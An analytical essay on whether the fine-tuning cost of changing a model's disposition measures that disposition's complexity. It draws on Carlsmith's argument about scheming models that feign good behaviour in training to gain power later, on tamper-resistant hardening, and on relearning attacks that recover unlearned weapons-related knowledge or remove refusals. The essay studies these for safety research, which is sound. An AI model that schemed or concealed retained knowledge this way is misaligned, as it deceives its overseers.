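# Does the cost of fine-tuning a disposition away measure its complexity? The evidence from relearning attacks and tamper-resistant training

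## What fine-tuning cost is supposed to reveal about a model's goals

Fine-tuning is further training of an AI model that already works, usually on a small set of examples, to change how it behaves. Some behaviours take much more fine-tuning to change than others, and this might be because they are more complex. If so, the amount of fine-tuning needed would be useful evidence about a model's goals, because some arguments about which goals an AI system will end up with depend on how complex those goals are, and nobody has a direct way of measuring that.

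A language model computes its output from a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters, which developers set in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents and picks up most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning then continues the training on narrower material, such as examples of good answers to users' questions. Both stages consist of gradient steps. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples, works out which change in the weights would most reduce the error on that batch, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. The learning rate sets how far they move. A step count therefore means little without the learning rate, since a hundred steps at a high rate can change the weights more than a thousand at a low one.

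Fine-tuning can alter a model's capabilities, which are what it knows or can do, or its dispositions, which are what it tends to do across situations. If a chat model refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, the microbiology it learned in pretraining is a capability and its tendency to refuse is a disposition. Either can exist without the other. Fine-tuning can remove the refusal without teaching the model any microbiology, and a model that never learned microbiology can try to comply with every request and still give no useful answers about the pathogen. A goal is a broad disposition, a tendency to bring about one sort of outcome in many different situations.

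*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) bases a measurement on the same distinction. It defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities towards a given goal, and it infers those capabilities from the model's performance on subtasks. If a model does worse on the whole task than its subtask results show it could, the shortfall is in its disposition. Most of the models in the study had such a shortfall.

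### Why the complexity of a goal matters

The argument that most needs a measure of complexity is about scheming. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. He estimated that a goal-directed model trained with standard methods, somewhat better than human level and aware of its own situation, would have about a 25% chance of being a schemer. One reason to expect scheming is based on simplicity. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, because good behaviour now may protect the chance to pursue the goal later. A model that values good behaviour for its own sake needs a much more specific goal. So if training tends to produce simple goals, there are far more schemers' goals among which it could find a simple one.

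In *Simplicity arguments*, the part of his report that examines this reasoning, Carlsmith complains that people often use "simplicity" vaguely, and he distinguishes several meanings. Re-writing simplicity is the length of the program one would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. It is related to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, and both depend on the choice of language. Theorists usually dismiss this dependence as an additive constant, but Carlsmith is not sure that the constant is harmless here. Parameter simplicity is the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. He mostly uses this measure because it needs no arbitrary choice of language and because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate. He sets aside "trivial simplicity", where "simple" just means "probable beforehand",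 because it makes the claim that simple goals are likelier true by definition.

Carlsmith thinks the most compelling reason training would favour simple goals is that they use fewer parameters, which leaves more for other computation that earns reward. He also mentions evidence that randomly initialised networks tend to compute simple functions, though he had not looked into it in depth.

His estimates of the schemer's advantage are small. He starts from a toy analysis by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, in which a model's complexity is roughly a sum:

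complexity of the world model + complexity of the optimisation procedure + complexity of the goal

Only the last term differs between a schemer and a well-meaning model. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, at most 1% of them represent concepts as complex as honesty, and the model has at least 10,000 such concepts. Then each concept takes at most about a million parameters on average, and leaving honesty out of the goal saves at most about a millionth of the model's parameters. Even that overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty, helpfulness and reward to pass as well-meaning. The comparison should therefore count only the extra parameters needed to turn a concept the model already has into its goal.

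Hubinger describes that extra complexity as the complexity of a pointer, roughly "go for that", aimed at a part of the world model. A complicated concept may not need a longer pointer than a simple one, but suppose it can. If the model has 2^50 concepts (about a quadrillion) that could serve as goals, it can label each one with 50 bits. Carlsmith assumes that the labelling is reasonably efficient, that a well-meaning goal has a label of about average length, and that each bit takes one parameter. On those assumptions, the schemer's goal needs at most 50 fewer parameters than the well-meaning one, or one twenty-billionth of the model's total.

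Whether 50 bits is a little or a lot depends on how training converts simplicity into probability, which is the weakest part of the argument. Fifty bits is a negligible share of capacity, but makes an enormous difference under a prior that halves with every extra bit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI", uses such a prior over theories of the world, and notes that ten extra bits of hidden agentic instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less probable before any evidence is considered. By the same rule, 50 bits would make it about 10^15 times less probable. However, gradient descent does not weigh theories in this Bayesian way, and Carlsmith declines to assume that it picks models in proportion to their simplicity. He also doubts that training a model to collect gold coins would produce a hydrogen maximiser, as it should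 if simplicity alone determined the outcome and "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal. He thinks schemers probably can have simpler goals, but he gives the point little independent weight and guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning a schemer must do outweighs it.

### Whether a goal is a separate part

Each of these estimates treats the goal as a component with its own size. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay from the AI Optimists blog, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this view, which they call goal realism. It holds that a model has a "goal slot" separate from the machinery that pursues whatever the slot contains. They respond that networks generally do better when developers train them end to end for a task than when developers assemble them from reusable modules. They also quote an argument from Beren Millidge that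 full separation is inefficient, because the system has to keep information that is useless for its current goal but might matter for another, and has to forgo shortcuts that suit only the current task. They therefore don't expect training to produce a goal slot. They favour goal reductionism, the view that a model learns a collection of heuristics that different contexts trigger, and that talk of its goal is a way of summarising the resulting behaviour.

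They add that even knowing a system's explicit inner objective may not help much in predicting its behaviour. Their example is a hospital planning system that uses a language model to generate several operation plans, scores each for the odds of a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest odds. They expect that, given enough candidates, such a system would choose plans that fool the scorer, such as endlessly cleaning the theatre and never operating, but would not blackmail the hospital's administrator into cancelling surgery.

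Belrose and Pope aim this objection first at the counting argument, not the simplicity argument. The counting argument infers that schemers are likely from the premise that there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. Belrose explained in a later comment that rejecting goal realism blocks one way of defending that inference. They have other objections to the simplicity argument. They argue that if "simple" means "short in an efficient language", it is only another word for "likely". They also argue that parallel reasoning would predict that networks memorise their training examples and learn nothing general, because such a network could compute something as simple as a constant everywhere else, but real networks generalise well. The objection about slots still applies to the simplicity argument, because Hubinger's sum needs a separate term for the goal.

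Carlsmith anticipated this difficulty in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, another part of the 2023 report, where he says it is an open question whether the cognition of real models divides into a goal and an engine. In the messy case, goal-directedness comes from a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires, with no sharp line between values, beliefs and skills. He places humans somewhere in the middle. People can reason through a task they have never met before, which suggests a reusable engine of some sort, but they also reach impulsively for a cookie they did not want until they passed the jar.

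His reply to Belrose and Pope, posted under their essay, defends the reality of goals more directly. When he buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there, he represents both that aim and how the flight serves it, and any good explanation of the purchase will mention both. He argues that a model that reasoned this way would really have goals. He grants that if models turn out to be goal-directed only in some weaker sense, scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis. He also answers the parody about memorising, saying that a function that fits the training data and then switches to a constant does not seem simple to him.

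The reply supports talk of a model's goals more than it supports the 50-parameter figure. A wish to visit New York can explain why someone bought a ticket without being a detachable part of their brain, but the figure assumes that a goal is a detachable part of the model. Carlsmith accepts that, in a messy model, turning a non-schemer into a schemer might therefore take substantial changes to its heuristics, tastes and patterns of attention. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that weights do not directly encode goals at all, because a classifier reading the raw weights of up to 1,000 small networks could not tell which of two tasks each had learned. That is weak evidence about any single model, since separate networks can store the same function in different ways.

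### The proxy claim and its test

Fine-tuning looks like a way to replace these guesses with a measurement. Here, fine-tuning cost means the amount of training needed to change a behaviour to a stated degree, counted in steps, examples, parameters or bits. The complexity of a disposition means the length in bits of the shortest description that specifies it, given a model that already has the capabilities. The proxy claim is that a disposition that takes more fine-tuning to change is more complex. In the running example, if a model's refusals take ten times as many examples to train away as its habit of apologising, the claim implies that refusal has the longer description. Fine-tuning cost can refer either to removing a disposition from a model that has it (removal cost) or to putting it into a model that lacks it (instilling cost), and the two may differ.

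Nobody seems to have made this claim explicitly about goals. It is a reconstruction of the step needed to put measured numbers into the simplicity argument. The closest published claims are about tasks. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task, given a model's weights, as the length of the shortest program that uses those weights to reach a target score. Nobody can compute that length, so they look for short programs that reach the score, using fine-tuning among other methods, and treat the length of each as an upper bound. Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, had earlier defined a distance between tasks in terms of complexity and presented it as a lower bound on the cost of fine-tuning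 from one task to the other. The cost can be far higher than the distance. They cite networks that trained on slightly blurred images and then could not adapt to the same images in focus, although the two tasks are intuitively close.

Both results suggest that a change requiring little fine-tuning, measured in suitable units, is evidence of low complexity, because the complexity cannot exceed the amount of fine-tuning required. But needing a lot of fine-tuning is little evidence of high complexity until one has ruled out other causes of slow training. The claim that the amount of fine-tuning is a proxy for complexity requires both inferences to hold.

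The method still has two advantages. Anyone with access to the weights can run the training and measure how much is needed. It also holds capabilities roughly fixed, because fine-tuning starts from a model that already has the concepts, and Carlsmith says what matters is the extra complexity of turning a concept into a goal. But if goals and skills are as tangled as the messy picture suggests, some of the training goes into reworking skills. The measurements are also too coarse. Some of the short programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found are about 1.2 million bits long, while the difference at stake in Carlsmith's estimate is 50 bits.

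Developers have their own reasons for making models hard to alter, which allows a direct test of whether fine-tuning cost tracks complexity. Hardening is any change to a model that makes it harder for later fine-tuning to alter a chosen behaviour. In one form, tamper-resistant training, developers train the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Suppose two copies of a model refuse the same requests, and developers harden one. If hardening raises the cost of changing the disposition to refuse without changing its complexity, cost does not track complexity. One clear case would refute the proxy claim as a general rule, though cost might still track complexity among models that nobody has hardened.

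It is hard to show that hardening a model against fine-tuning leaves a disposition's complexity unchanged. Hardening changes the weights and may also change the disposition, so that the model refuses in more situations or on different grounds. Someone who thinks fine-tuning cost tracks complexity could then say that the cost rose because the refusal became more complex. Showing that the original and hardened copies match on the tested prompts only partly answers this objection, since they may differ on others. The strictest comparison uses a function-preserving change, which alters the weights but leaves every output the same.

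Experiments on unlearning also bear on the claim. Unlearning trains a model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. A relearning attack fine-tunes the unlearned model on a little data to see whether the knowledge comes back. These experiments target a capability, so their evidence about dispositions is indirect, but the same reasoning applies. If the unlearned model recovers a body of facts much faster than a comparable model that never had them can learn them, the same facts require different amounts of training, and the difference comes from what the unlearned model's weights still hold.

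## Choosing the unit of cost: steps, examples or bits

The proxy claim is about lengths in bits, but most fine-tuning experiments report cost in steps or examples, which can't be compared directly with a length. Writing the training run as a computer program makes the comparison possible, because the program has a length in bits. This conversion also shows that a measured cost can't prove as much as the proxy claim requires.

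### From strings to behaviours

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line loop can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the record itself.

The choice of programming language adds at most a constant to a string's Kolmogorov complexity, because a program in one language can run in another with a simulator placed in front of it, and the simulator's length doesn't depend on the string. A more serious difficulty is that no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which.

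A behaviour covers many inputs and a model may show it imperfectly, so the definition needs adapting. For Vergara-Browne and colleagues, a task consists of the possible inputs, a probability for each input, and a function that scores the answers. A program's score is its average over the inputs. In symbols, their measure of complexity for a target score δ and a model with weights θ is:

C(task at δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that can read θ and scores at least δ

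Refusal fits this definition if the inputs are users' requests and the program earns a point for each dangerous request it refuses and each harmless one it answers. A program with access to the model's weights only has to specify how to use them, while one without a model would have to contain everything needed to understand the requests. Raising the target score never reduces the complexity. Running time doesn't count, so a program that runs for a year may be simpler than one that runs for a second.

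### Three ways to write a short program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs in three ways and recorded the length and score of each.

A program can contain training data and code that trains the model on that data, then uses the trained model to answer questions. To save space, the program stores the data compressed by arithmetic coding, which uses the model's own predictions to encode each token (a word or part of a word). A token to which the model assigned probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1000 takes about ten.

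Alternatively, a program can store the result of training instead of the data. Storing every changed weight would take far too much space, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues mostly used LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to each chosen weight matrix. These additions are called an adapter. The researchers counted 16 bits for each adapter parameter, and also tried a variant in which the precision is learned during training.

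The last option leaves the weights unchanged. The program contains a compressed prompt and puts it in front of every question. The prompt includes a few worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task.

Prompts scored best among very short programs, training data at middling lengths, and adapters where length hardly mattered. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. A program of 4,358 bits raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The Python script of a prompt program takes up 3,704 bits, so if this was a prompt program, as its length suggests, the prompt itself needed only about 650 bits. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

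The last few points of a score can take many more bits. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score of 67.6%, and about 25 million to reach its best on IFEval, a test of following instructions such as "use only lowercase". For post-trained versions of the models, which the developers had already fine-tuned after pretraining, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further gain. This may be partly because post-training had included the training data for both tests. A task's complexity for Olmo3 therefore depends on the starting checkpoint, and an experimenter who compares two dispositions has to measure both from the same one.

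### Converting examples to bits

The programs that contain training data give a simple conversion:

bits ≈ examples × tokens per example × bits per token

Suppose someone trains away a model's refusals with 100 examples of 200 tokens each, and encoding them with the model takes 1.5 bits per token. The data then take 100 × 200 × 1.5 = 30,000 bits. With ten examples in each batch, one pass over the data is ten steps. Ten passes take a hundred steps but add only a few bits to the program, because it still stores each example once and only has to change "repeat once" to "repeat ten times".

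The figure of 1.5 is only an illustration. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* puts the usual value for language-model datasets at around 1 bit per token, while Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates about 3 bits for text late in pretraining. At those rates, the same hundred examples would contain between 20,000 and 60,000 bits. Measuring the value is better than assuming it and takes little extra work, because training software already records the loss on each batch. The loss is the amount of information needed to encode the batch, usually in natural-log units, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. Adding up the loss over the first pass gives the total.

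Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why this works with a story about two people, Alice and Bob, who own identical copies of a model. Alice wants Bob to have her fine-tuned version. Instead of sending billions of weights, she encodes the answer to the first training example using the current model's predictions. Bob decodes it, and both train on it in exactly the same way. They repeat this for every example. If ℓ(θ, x, y) is the number of bits that a model with weights θ needs to encode answer y to input x, Alice sends

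ℓ(θ₀, x₁, y₁) + ℓ(θ₁, x₂, y₂) + … + ℓ(θₙ₋₁, xₙ, yₙ)

bits in all. Later examples tend to cost less because the model has learned from earlier ones. At the end Bob has all the answers and can make any further passes on his own, so, as *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) puts it, the code transmits the learned model implicitly. The saving can be large. With this method, *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) encoded the labels of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in 4,100 bits, about 2% of their uncompressed size, using a network that reached 99.5% accuracy on new digits.

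In the story, however, Bob already has the inputs. A self-contained program has to store them too, so the cost of removing refusals should include the users' requests as well as the model's new answers, even if the training loss excludes the requests.

Much of the 30,000 bits will describe wording that has nothing to do with refusal. Donoway and colleagues try to isolate the useful part with excess description length, which is the number of bits Alice sends minus the number the final model would need to encode the same number of fresh examples. If the trained model in the example still needs 1.4 bits per token on new data, the excess is 30,000 − 28,000 = 2,000 bits. On random labels the excess is zero on average, however long the training, because there is nothing to learn that would help with new examples.

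Using this measure, *Bits That Count* (2026) found that a few bits in a single example can sometimes unlock much of a model's best performance if the model already has the capability, whereas teaching it a new capability takes orders of magnitude more. These experiments were on tasks, but they suggest that if changing a disposition takes a great deal of information, some of the training has probably taught the model skills. The 2,000 bits are not an upper bound on complexity, though, because nobody has written a 2,000-bit program that produces the new behaviour.

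Reinforcement learning needs a different conversion. The model generates its own answers, and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Thinking Machines Lab argues that common policy-gradient methods learn at most about one bit from each answer, because the reward shows only whether the answer succeeded. Its training run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers to each, which gives at most about 320,000 bits, although each answer may have been thousands of tokens long. A program that repeated such a run could regenerate the answers from a fixed random seed, so it would only have to store the problems and the rewards.

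### Counting parameters

Cost can also mean the number of parameters that have to change. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) introduced a way to make this number small. The experimenter picks a number d, much smaller than the model's full count of weights, and trains only a list v of d numbers. A fixed random projection P spreads v over all the weights:

new weights = original weights + P(v)

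The experimenter increases d until training v produces a satisfactory score. The smallest d that works is the intrinsic dimension. By convention, a satisfactory score is 90% of what full training achieves, so if full training reaches 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied this to pretrained models. RoBERTa-Large needed 207 parameters to learn to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases. They interpreted this number as the task's description length given the model, since anyone with the original weights can reconstruct the fine-tuned version from the 207 numbers and the seed that generates the projection. The older and smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608. Intrinsic dimension also fell steadily during pretraining, which fits the idea that the more a model has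 already learned, the less information it needs to learn a new task.

More recent methods have needed smaller updates. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K by training 13 parameters, which take up 208 bits. (They also list a score of 88.2% from earlier work for the same model before this training, so the size of the gain depends on how one tests the starting point.) Supervised training on worked answers reached only 83% with 13 parameters, and in general needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps towards longer answers.

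There is less evidence about dispositions. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) reports that a model learned a made-up word that makes it give short answers. The word has 4,096 trainable parameters.

Parameters still have to be converted to bits, and the number of bits each one holds varies. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters to memorise random sequences of tokens, which a model can predict better only by storing information about them. LoRA adapters held between 2 and 3.4 bits per parameter, well below the 16 bits the number format allows. Adapters on the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, held about 2.0, while adapters of the same size on the layers that process each position separately held 3.1. Prompt tuning, which trains a set of artificial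 input words, stored only 0.19 bits per parameter.

One training run can therefore have several sizes. The smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, has about 3 million parameters, which take 48 million bits to store at 16 bits each. At the 2 to 2.5 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured for the thinnest adapters, they could hold 6 to 7.5 million bits. If Thinking Machines Lab is right about reinforcement learning, its mathematics run with such an adapter supplied no more than 320,000 bits. The word for short answers takes 65,536 bits to store as 16-bit numbers, but may hold fewer than 800 if it behaves like prompt tuning. The lower figures suggest that shorter descriptions exist, but only the stored sizes are lengths of something anyone has written down.

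### What a cheap change proves

Suppose a fine-tuning run takes a model to the target score. Whoever ran it can write a program that repeats it, with the same data, settings and random seed. Call the length of this program L. It reaches the target, and the shortest program that does so cannot be longer, so

C(task at δ | θ) ≤ L

A small L therefore proves that the complexity is small, but when L is large, there may still be a much shorter program that nobody has found.

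This is a real possibility, as one of Vergara-Browne and colleagues' results shows. SmolLM3, a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 50 billion bits. That is roughly the size of all its weights at 16 bits each, so the program presumably contains a complete replacement model. But the training data for the task compress to about 30 million bits, and a program that stored the data and repeated the training exactly should produce the same weights at less than a thousandth of the length. The 13-parameter result is another example. Before it, the smallest ordinary adapter for a model of that size had millions of parameters, and using that number as the complexity of doing school mathematics would have overestimated it by a factor of more than 100,000.

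Proving that a behaviour is complex requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general procedure for that. Failed searches for a shorter program are some evidence of complexity. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten their programs by combining a little training data with a few trained parameters, but got no improvement. They say they cannot tell whether their programs were already close to the shortest or this particular idea just didn't work.

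Upper bounds alone can't support the proxy claim. If it takes 1,000 examples to remove a model's refusals and 100 to stop it apologising, then at 300 bits per example the first change has a complexity of at most 300,000 bits and the second of at most 30,000. Both bounds would still hold if the first change had a complexity of 500 bits and the second 5,000, so the tenfold difference in examples doesn't show which is more complex.

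Even when a behaviour is easy to train in, we can infer that it is simple only under certain conditions. The change must take few bits, which a small number of steps doesn't guarantee, since ten steps with 10,000 examples in each batch could involve 100,000 examples. The model must also reach the target on the whole range of inputs that defines the behaviour, and a small test set may miss some of them. Finally, the bound applies to the behaviour that training produces, given the starting model. If the run instils a refusal, this is the complexity that the proxy claim is about. If it removes one, the bound is on the complexity of complying, given a model that refuses, and relating that to the complexity of the refusal also requires the chain rule, which describes how complexities add up.

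The choice of programming language also limits how finely two complexities can be compared. Changing the language can shift each complexity by up to some constant α, and therefore the difference between them by up to 2α. A gap of 50 bits, like the one in Carlsmith's estimate for schemers, could easily change sign. Running both measurements with the same script removes one source of noise, but it does not make that script's language the right one for describing goals.

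### What else moves the numbers

Every unit depends on things other than the behaviour, and each is useful for a different purpose.

| Unit | What can change it while the behaviour stays the same | What it says about complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Learning rate, batch size, optimiser, scale of the weights | Almost nothing, since a short loop can run for any number of steps |
| Examples | Length, quality and order of the examples | An upper bound, after conversion to bits |
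| Parameters | Training method, where the parameters sit, numerical precision | An upper bound, after conversion to bits |
| Bits | Method of compression, programming language | An upper bound |

Steps are the least informative of the three units. The same data can work quickly or slowly depending on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights, and a developer can slow training by rescaling weights without changing the model's outputs. Using one learning rate throughout doesn't make step counts comparable either. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for training all the weights, and perhaps fifteen times in runs of under about a hundred steps. For a fair comparison, experimenters have to search for a good rate separately in each condition.

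Measuring cost in bits reduces the dependence on these settings but doesn't remove it. Donoway and colleagues point out that a high learning rate can produce a better final model while making the early predictions worse, which lengthens the code for the data. A low rate can do the reverse.

Better data can lower the parameter count as well as the number of examples. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports that a task's intrinsic dimension falls when its training examples contain more effective written reasoning. An experimenter with good examples of compliance and poor examples of not apologising could thus find refusal "simpler" than apologising only because of the difference in data. The parameter count also depends on the search method. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) notes that an estimate found by gradient descent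 depends on the optimiser and on how much error the experimenter tolerates, so it is not the true intrinsic dimension. In its experiments, deleting small weights and retraining the rest often achieved a low error with fewer parameters than the random projection needed.

The measurement also depends on the model's training history. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pretraining had included similar problems. Complexity given a model is supposed to depend on the model, so this difference isn't a measurement error. But a behaviour may look simple in one model only because that model's pretraining included something similar.

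The choice of target score can matter more than all of this. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, but closing 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands. Two laboratories could therefore measure the same change to the same model and get results that differ by a factor of a hundred, because one stopped at half and the other at 95%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the whole curve of score against program length instead of choosing a target. The curves for two dispositions might cross, in which case the one that is easier to change would depend on the size of the change. For example, refusal might take a shorter program than apologising to weaken, but a longer one to eliminate.

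## Testing whether unlearned knowledge is gone or hidden

Suppose a developer trains a model to lose its knowledge of dangerous microbiology, and the model then fails every question about it. The facts may be gone from the weights, or they may still be there and the model may have learned not to give them. Researchers can try to find out which with a relearning attack, which briefly fine-tunes the model. Like the proxy claim, this method treats the amount of fine-tuning needed to change a model's behavior as evidence about something inside the model that ordinary questions can't reveal.

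### Why a step count needs a control

Quick recovery is evidence of hidden knowledge only if a model that never had the knowledge would learn it more slowly. Suppose the unlearned model answers correctly again after 50 steps of fine-tuning. If a similar model that never learned the facts needs 5,000 steps, the unlearned model must have kept something useful. If that model also needs only 50, the fine-tuning has just taught the facts afresh. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) consider the lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with earlier tests that counted steps or examples. Slow recovery doesn't by itself show that the knowledge is gone, since a developer can harden a model to slow this kind of training.

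*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) compares facts that a model had learned earlier with closely matched facts it had never seen. The two groups have the same entities, answer vocabulary, sentence templates and amount of training, and differ only in whether the fact ever appeared in training. In every run, the model relearned the old facts faster than it learned the new ones, by an average of 0.177 nats (about a quarter of a bit). The gap was widest in the first steps and shrank towards zero as both groups neared their ceiling. An experimenter who compared only the end points of a long run could therefore miss it, so the comparison has to cover the whole learning curve.

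### A test with independent facts

Deeb and Roger start from a definition of removal. Unlearning has removed the answer to a question if the weights would not be predictably different had the answer been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 instead, a model that had truly lost this fact should end up with the same weights, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols, where Y is the answer, θ the weights before unlearning and U the unlearning procedure, removal means

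I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I stands for mutual information, the number of bits you learn about one quantity by knowing another. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from other facts.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a test. They collect facts that have little bearing on one another and apply unlearning to all of them. Then they fine-tune the model on 628 of the facts and test it on 157 others. Learning when Pac-Man came out doesn't help a model infer when Juan Carlos became king of Spain, so a good score on the 157 has to come from what the weights already held. The fine-tuning can, however, undo a general tendency to withhold such facts. The experimenter can also train for longer than in an ordinary relearning attack, because there is little risk of teaching the test answers by accident.

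The model, usually Llama 3 8B, had learned three of the researchers' four sets of facts in pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions from a range of subjects, and questions from WMDP, a benchmark of facts that are related to weapons but less dangerous in themselves. Many WMDP questions overlap, and removing the overlaps cut 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity to 785. The fourth set paired random names with random birth years, which the researchers first taught the model by fine-tuning.

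They tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference pushes the model's error up on the facts to forget while training it normally on other text. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disturbs the model's internal activity when it reads about the unwanted topic. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. In the main results, none of these was allowed to cost the model more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. The researchers then calculated a recovery rate:

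recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

On the three sets from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method. Even when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the dates.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates recovery because the questions have four options, so guessing gets 25%. Suppose the original model scores 70% and the unlearned one 62%. The recovery rate is 89%, but the unlearned model has regained only 37 of the original's 45 points above chance, or 82%, which is still most of the knowledge.

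For the birth years, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. Since the original model can't score more than 100%, a rate below 35% means an accuracy below 35%. When Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never learned the birth years, its best accuracy was 31.2%. So after those two methods, the model knew hardly more than one that had never learned the years. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge in a superficial way that is easy to reverse. If so, experiments that first teach a model some facts and then remove them will make unlearning look more thorough than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

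This result depended on a detail of the data. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birth years, and retraining recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and retraining no longer did so.

A low score could also mean that the test is too weak to find facts that are still there. To check this, Deeb and Roger built a model containing facts that they knew were hidden, not removed. They taught it the birth years while holding the second half of its layers fixed, until it got 98% right. Then they held the first half fixed and applied unlearning to the second half, so the layers that had learned the facts never changed again. They also trained the model to keep giving other people's birth years, to make the hiding selective. Its accuracy on the hidden years was 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

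A rough calculation converts these accuracies into bits. A question with four equally likely options takes two bits to answer. A model that is right 83% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the wrong options, has about 1.07 of those bits per question, or about 170 bits over 157 questions. At 35% accuracy, the total is about 6 bits. The 628 training facts contain far more than 170 bits, but no information about the test answers. So the conclusion that the weights held the tested facts depends on the training data leaving out those answers, and would stand even if the retraining had taken a long time and a lot of compute.

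The test can still miss knowledge that survived, because retraining on some facts might not recover the others if each is hidden in a different part of the network. So although a high score is strong evidence that the knowledge survived, a low score is weaker evidence that it is gone.

### Recovery from text that lacks the answers

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used the same idea with text only loosely related to the missing knowledge. In one experiment, they unlearned everything about ten invented authors from TOFU, a question-and-answer benchmark, then fine-tuned the model on text that mentioned one of an author's books but not another. Asked to complete a list of the author's works, the unlearned model had offered "Tensor Law". After relearning, it gave the correct title, "Le Petit Sultan", which appeared nowhere in the relearning text. In another experiment,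 they fine-tuned a model on Harry Potter excerpts that excluded every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". The model had named "Emily" as the champion of the house-elves before this fine-tuning, and it named Hermione Granger afterward. These attacks recovered the missing words more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light, and less often when it had gone further.

Fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge even when the training text is unrelated to it. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) unlearned biology from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering its score on biology questions from 64.6% to 7.4%. Fine-tuning on ordinary web text brought the score back to 64.7%. The low score was itself a sign that the knowledge had survived. A model that knew no biology would get about 25% by guessing, whereas this one mostly failed to answer,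 but was right 47.2% of the time when it did.

Researchers disagree about which texts best restore unlearned knowledge. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, reports that relearning is more effective the more the text overlaps with what the model unlearned. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes this mainly to the form of the sentences. It finds that text about other people in the same format brings the information back, but text about the same people in a different format doesn't. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, likewise found that relearning tends to need fewer examples when they have the same format as the unlearning data. A matching format can't be essential, though, because Deeb and Roger unlearned their facts as plain statements and recovered them with multiple-choice questions. The amount of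 fine-tuning needed to recover the same knowledge from the same weights can therefore depend on how the relearning examples are written.

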